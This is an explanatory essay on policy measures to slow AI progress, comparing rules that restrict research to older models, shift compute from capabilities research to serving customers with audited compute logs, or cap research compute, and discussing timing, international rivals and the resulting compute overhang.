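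The AI Futures Project suggests a much stricter version, in which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may do AI research. No model trained during a nine-month takeoff could then contribute to it, so the feedback loop would run far more slowly. The project adds that people who doubt AI can accelerate its own development have little reason to object, since they would expect the rule to change little.

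### Moving compute from research to customers

Other proposals act on compute directly. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed slowing AI by changing how companies use their existing chips. In their example, a company with no limits uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research. That covers experiments, training, data generation, the AI agents that help with them, and 2 percentage points of customer use that the company later trains on. Under the proposed pacing, the 66% falls to 20%, and the share for serving customers rises to 51%. Companies would still earn money from their chips, which makes this easier to accept than switching the chips off.

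The rule only works if outsiders can check it. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log all its computing work, sort it into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Independent auditors would verify the figures. Deciding what counts as capabilities research is difficult because much safety research also makes AI more useful. Dean and Larsen do not think the basic system would withstand a determined effort to cheat, but they estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, auditors could easily distinguish a company at 20% from one at 66%.

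The AI Futures Project would go further once AI can do all of a company's coding. It suggests using at least 70% of compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Companies would have to publish nearly all of the safety work. If a company used its safety compute to improve its own models, rivals could read what it discovered, so regulators would not need to judge every project's purpose. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of only about 5% while it worked out the details.

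Cutting research compute from 66% to 20% leaves 30% of the original amount. Under the formula Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, which gives research compute an exponent of 0.45, software would then improve at 58% of its old pace if research labour stayed the same. But AI agents that do research also run on the restricted chips. If they did all the research labour and their number fell in proportion to compute, the pace would drop to 30%. Either slowdown would be comparable to or larger than the one expected from scarcer chips.

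But it would not last if the company kept buying chips, because a limit on the share of compute used for research still allows the amount to grow. The table shows research compute relative to today's level for a company whose total compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's has.

| Rule for capabilities research | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit, 66% of compute | 1 | 4 | 16 |
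| At most 20% of compute | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Fixed cap at today's amount | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The company limited to using 20% of its compute for research would be back at today's amount of research compute in about ten months. With a 10% limit, it would take about sixteen months. To hold research compute down for longer, a regulator would have to keep lowering the limit. Companies might also buy chips faster than before, because customers would be paying for more of them.

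### Capping research compute

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute that a company may use for research and development. The cap is meant to slow algorithmic progress, and so prevent a software intelligence explosion or at least make it less sudden. According to the post, token taxes (charges on the use of AI), moratoriums on new data centres and six-month pauses in training runs all have significant downsides when used alone.

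A cap seems to fit the problem better than those measures. A moratorium on data centres leaves existing chips free for research, which is where a software-driven takeoff would happen. A pause that covers only large training runs lets experiments continue, so after six months companies would have better methods and could make up some of the lost progress in one run. A fixed cap also restricts experiments, but algorithmic efficiency could keep rising under it, and the same compute would support more and better AI researchers each year. If AI can accelerate its own progress on a fixed stock of chips, a cap at today's level would only delay the acceleration.

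Timing is a problem for any constant limit. The AI Futures Project finds that restricting research to a fixed share of compute adds most of the extra time while AI capabilities are still fairly low. That time would be more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help with safety research. The rule about older models slows the later stages more. The project would ultimately prefer to limit risk directly by having independent assessors judge how dangerous each company's work is, although it admits that companies would press the assessors for favourable judgements.

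How long a country could keep any of these limits depends on its rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, so it expects American rules alone to give people about a year at most. A year would be enough for Amodei's lower figure, and for a law passed at California's speed. An agreement that included China could provide years, perhaps decades, but without preparation, the two countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips while they worked out how to check each other's compliance.

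The longer a limit lasts, the more unused research capacity builds up. In the table, a company that had spent two years under the 20% rule could more than triple its research compute overnight by going back to 66%. After two years under the fixed cap, the increase could be sixteenfold. The AI Futures Project calls this unused capacity "dry tinder" and warns that a very fast takeoff could follow if an international agreement collapsed.
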